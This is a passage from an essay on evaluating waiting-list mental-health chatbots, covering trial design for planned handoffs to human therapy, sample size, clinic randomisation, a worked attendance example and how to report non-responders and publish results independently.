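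Comparing the planned handoff with the abrupt stop would show what planning the ending adds. Comparing the abrupt stop with usual waiting would show the chatbot's effect when nobody plans its exit, as often happens now. Without the abrupt-stop group, researchers couldn't tell whether a good result came from the planned ending or from months of conversation.

Everyone offered the chatbot should know from the start that it is temporary, and all three groups should keep their place in the queue and have a human to contact in a crisis. Researchers should not assign people at high risk of suicide to an abrupt stop, so the trial would provide little evidence on how to end support for them. Researchers should randomise participants at the beginning, because a planned exit starts with the first conversation. They should then analyse all participants in their assigned groups, even those who never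 opened the app.

Follow-up has to continue into therapy. Researchers could measure symptoms and contact with other people at three, six and twelve months after randomisation, and use the service's records to track sessions attended, dropout and time without support. They should time the measurements from randomisation because a good handoff might lead to therapy starting sooner. Measuring everyone four weeks after their first session would also leave out people who never had one. The interviewers should not know which group each person was in, though the therapists inevitably will.

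The trial would need to be far larger than the London trial of Wysa, which randomised 76 people. Suppose that 27% of people in the abrupt-stop group still need help and don't get it, and that a planned handoff would reduce this to 20%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 570 people in each group, or roughly 1,700 in all, before allowing for dropout.

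Researchers must also choose whether to randomise patients or clinics. If therapists see patients from all three groups, they may start asking everyone the questions that the summaries prompted, which would make the groups more alike. The trial of teenagers leaving child services avoided this by randomising 40 clinics. But patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so a trial that randomises clinics needs more people.

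If the planned handoff produced better results, the cause might be the coordinator's phone calls rather than anything the chatbot did. Researchers should record how much staff time each group received, and a later trial could test the phone call alone.

### When fewer people attend and more get help

People who recover while waiting for therapy can make a good chatbot look bad. Suppose a service has 1,000 people on its waiting list and randomly assigns 500 to usual waiting and 500 to a chatbot with a planned handoff. When each person's first appointment is due, the service checks whether they still need therapy.

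| | Usual waiting | Planned handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Still need therapy | 450 | 350 |
| Of these, attend | 315 (70%) | 273 (78%) |
| Recovered | 50 | 150 |
| Of these, attend anyway | 15 (30%) | 45 (30%) |
| Total attendance | 330 of 500 (66%) | 318 of 500 (64%) |
| Still need therapy and don't attend | 135 of 500 (27%) | 77 of 500 (15%) |

Raw attendance is slightly higher with usual waiting. Among people who still need therapy, however, attendance is eight percentage points higher with the planned handoff. A manager who judged the chatbot by how many appointments it filled might cancel it, even though 58 fewer people who needed help went without it.

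However, the comparison of 78% with 70% has a weakness, because the chatbot may have changed who was still in need. Suppose it helped an extra 100 people recover, only 42 of whom would have attended if they had stayed ill. Without the chatbot, 315 − 42 = 273 of the other 350 people in need would have attended, which is also 78%. In that case, the handoff didn't persuade anybody to attend, and the rate rose only because people who were unlikely to attend had recovered and left the calculation. The trial of teenagers leaving child services has a version of this problem, because its definition of need included how unwell people were at 15 months, which the managed transition could have affected.

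The last row of the table avoids the problem because it covers all 500 people in each group. The number left in need without help falls whether the chatbot helps people recover or the handoff helps them attend. That number should be the trial's main outcome, with attendance among those in need as a secondary one.

### People who don't reply

The table assumes that the service knows who has recovered. In practice, some people will miss the appointment and ignore the questionnaire, and the service may count them as recovered. Suppose it did this with 60 of the 150 people it classed as recovered in the planned-handoff group. If all 60 still needed therapy, the number of people in need without help would rise from 77 to 137, slightly more than in the usual-waiting group, and the chatbot's apparent benefit would disappear.

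Researchers should therefore report the result under both extreme assumptions, that all the silent people are well and that none of them are. They should do this for every group, since people on the usual waiting list go silent too. If the two assumptions lead to different conclusions, researchers need more data, which they can get with fairly little effort by phoning a random sample of the silent people, not just those who seem likely to answer. If staff reached 20 of the 60 and found that half still needed help, the best estimate would be 77 + 30 = 107, which is still better than 135.

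Someone who no longer wants the appointment should be able to cancel in one tap and say why. Cancelling can be a good exit if the person has recovered, because it frees a slot for someone else. But a text message saying "I'm fine" doesn't establish that they have recovered, so the service should still send the questionnaire.

### Who should collect and publish the results

The organisation that deploys the AI should collect the data, because it holds the attendance records and has a duty to the patients or pupils. An independent team should analyse the data. Employees of Ufonia and Limbic helped write the studies of their companies' tools, and suppliers have an interest in choosing which results to report. A health service or school district could use its contract to require the supplier to share usage data and to bar it from vetoing publication. It should also publish its choice of main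 outcome and its definition of need before the results come in, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

Published results should report how many people were offered the AI, how many used it, how many were still in need, and how many could not be reached. These counts would let another service check whether a high attendance rate came from good handoffs or from leaving people out. Contact with friends is private, so the service should ask about it in a short optional survey rather than search people's conversations.

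A service doesn't have to wait for a large trial. It could start with five items, the first two of which it probably already has:

- the last day on which the person had access to the AI
- the date of the first session that the person and a human both attended
- the reason for each cancelled or missed appointment
- one symptom questionnaire four weeks after the planned handoff, sent to everyone
- one question to the therapist about whether the summary changed the first session

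If a small service has enough staff to arrange a planned handoff for only half of the people about to lose chatbot access, it could reserve places for those at highest risk and assign the rest by lottery. This is fairer than helping whoever complains first, and it gives the service a randomised comparison of endings with and without a planned handoff for little more than the cost of the follow-up questionnaires.
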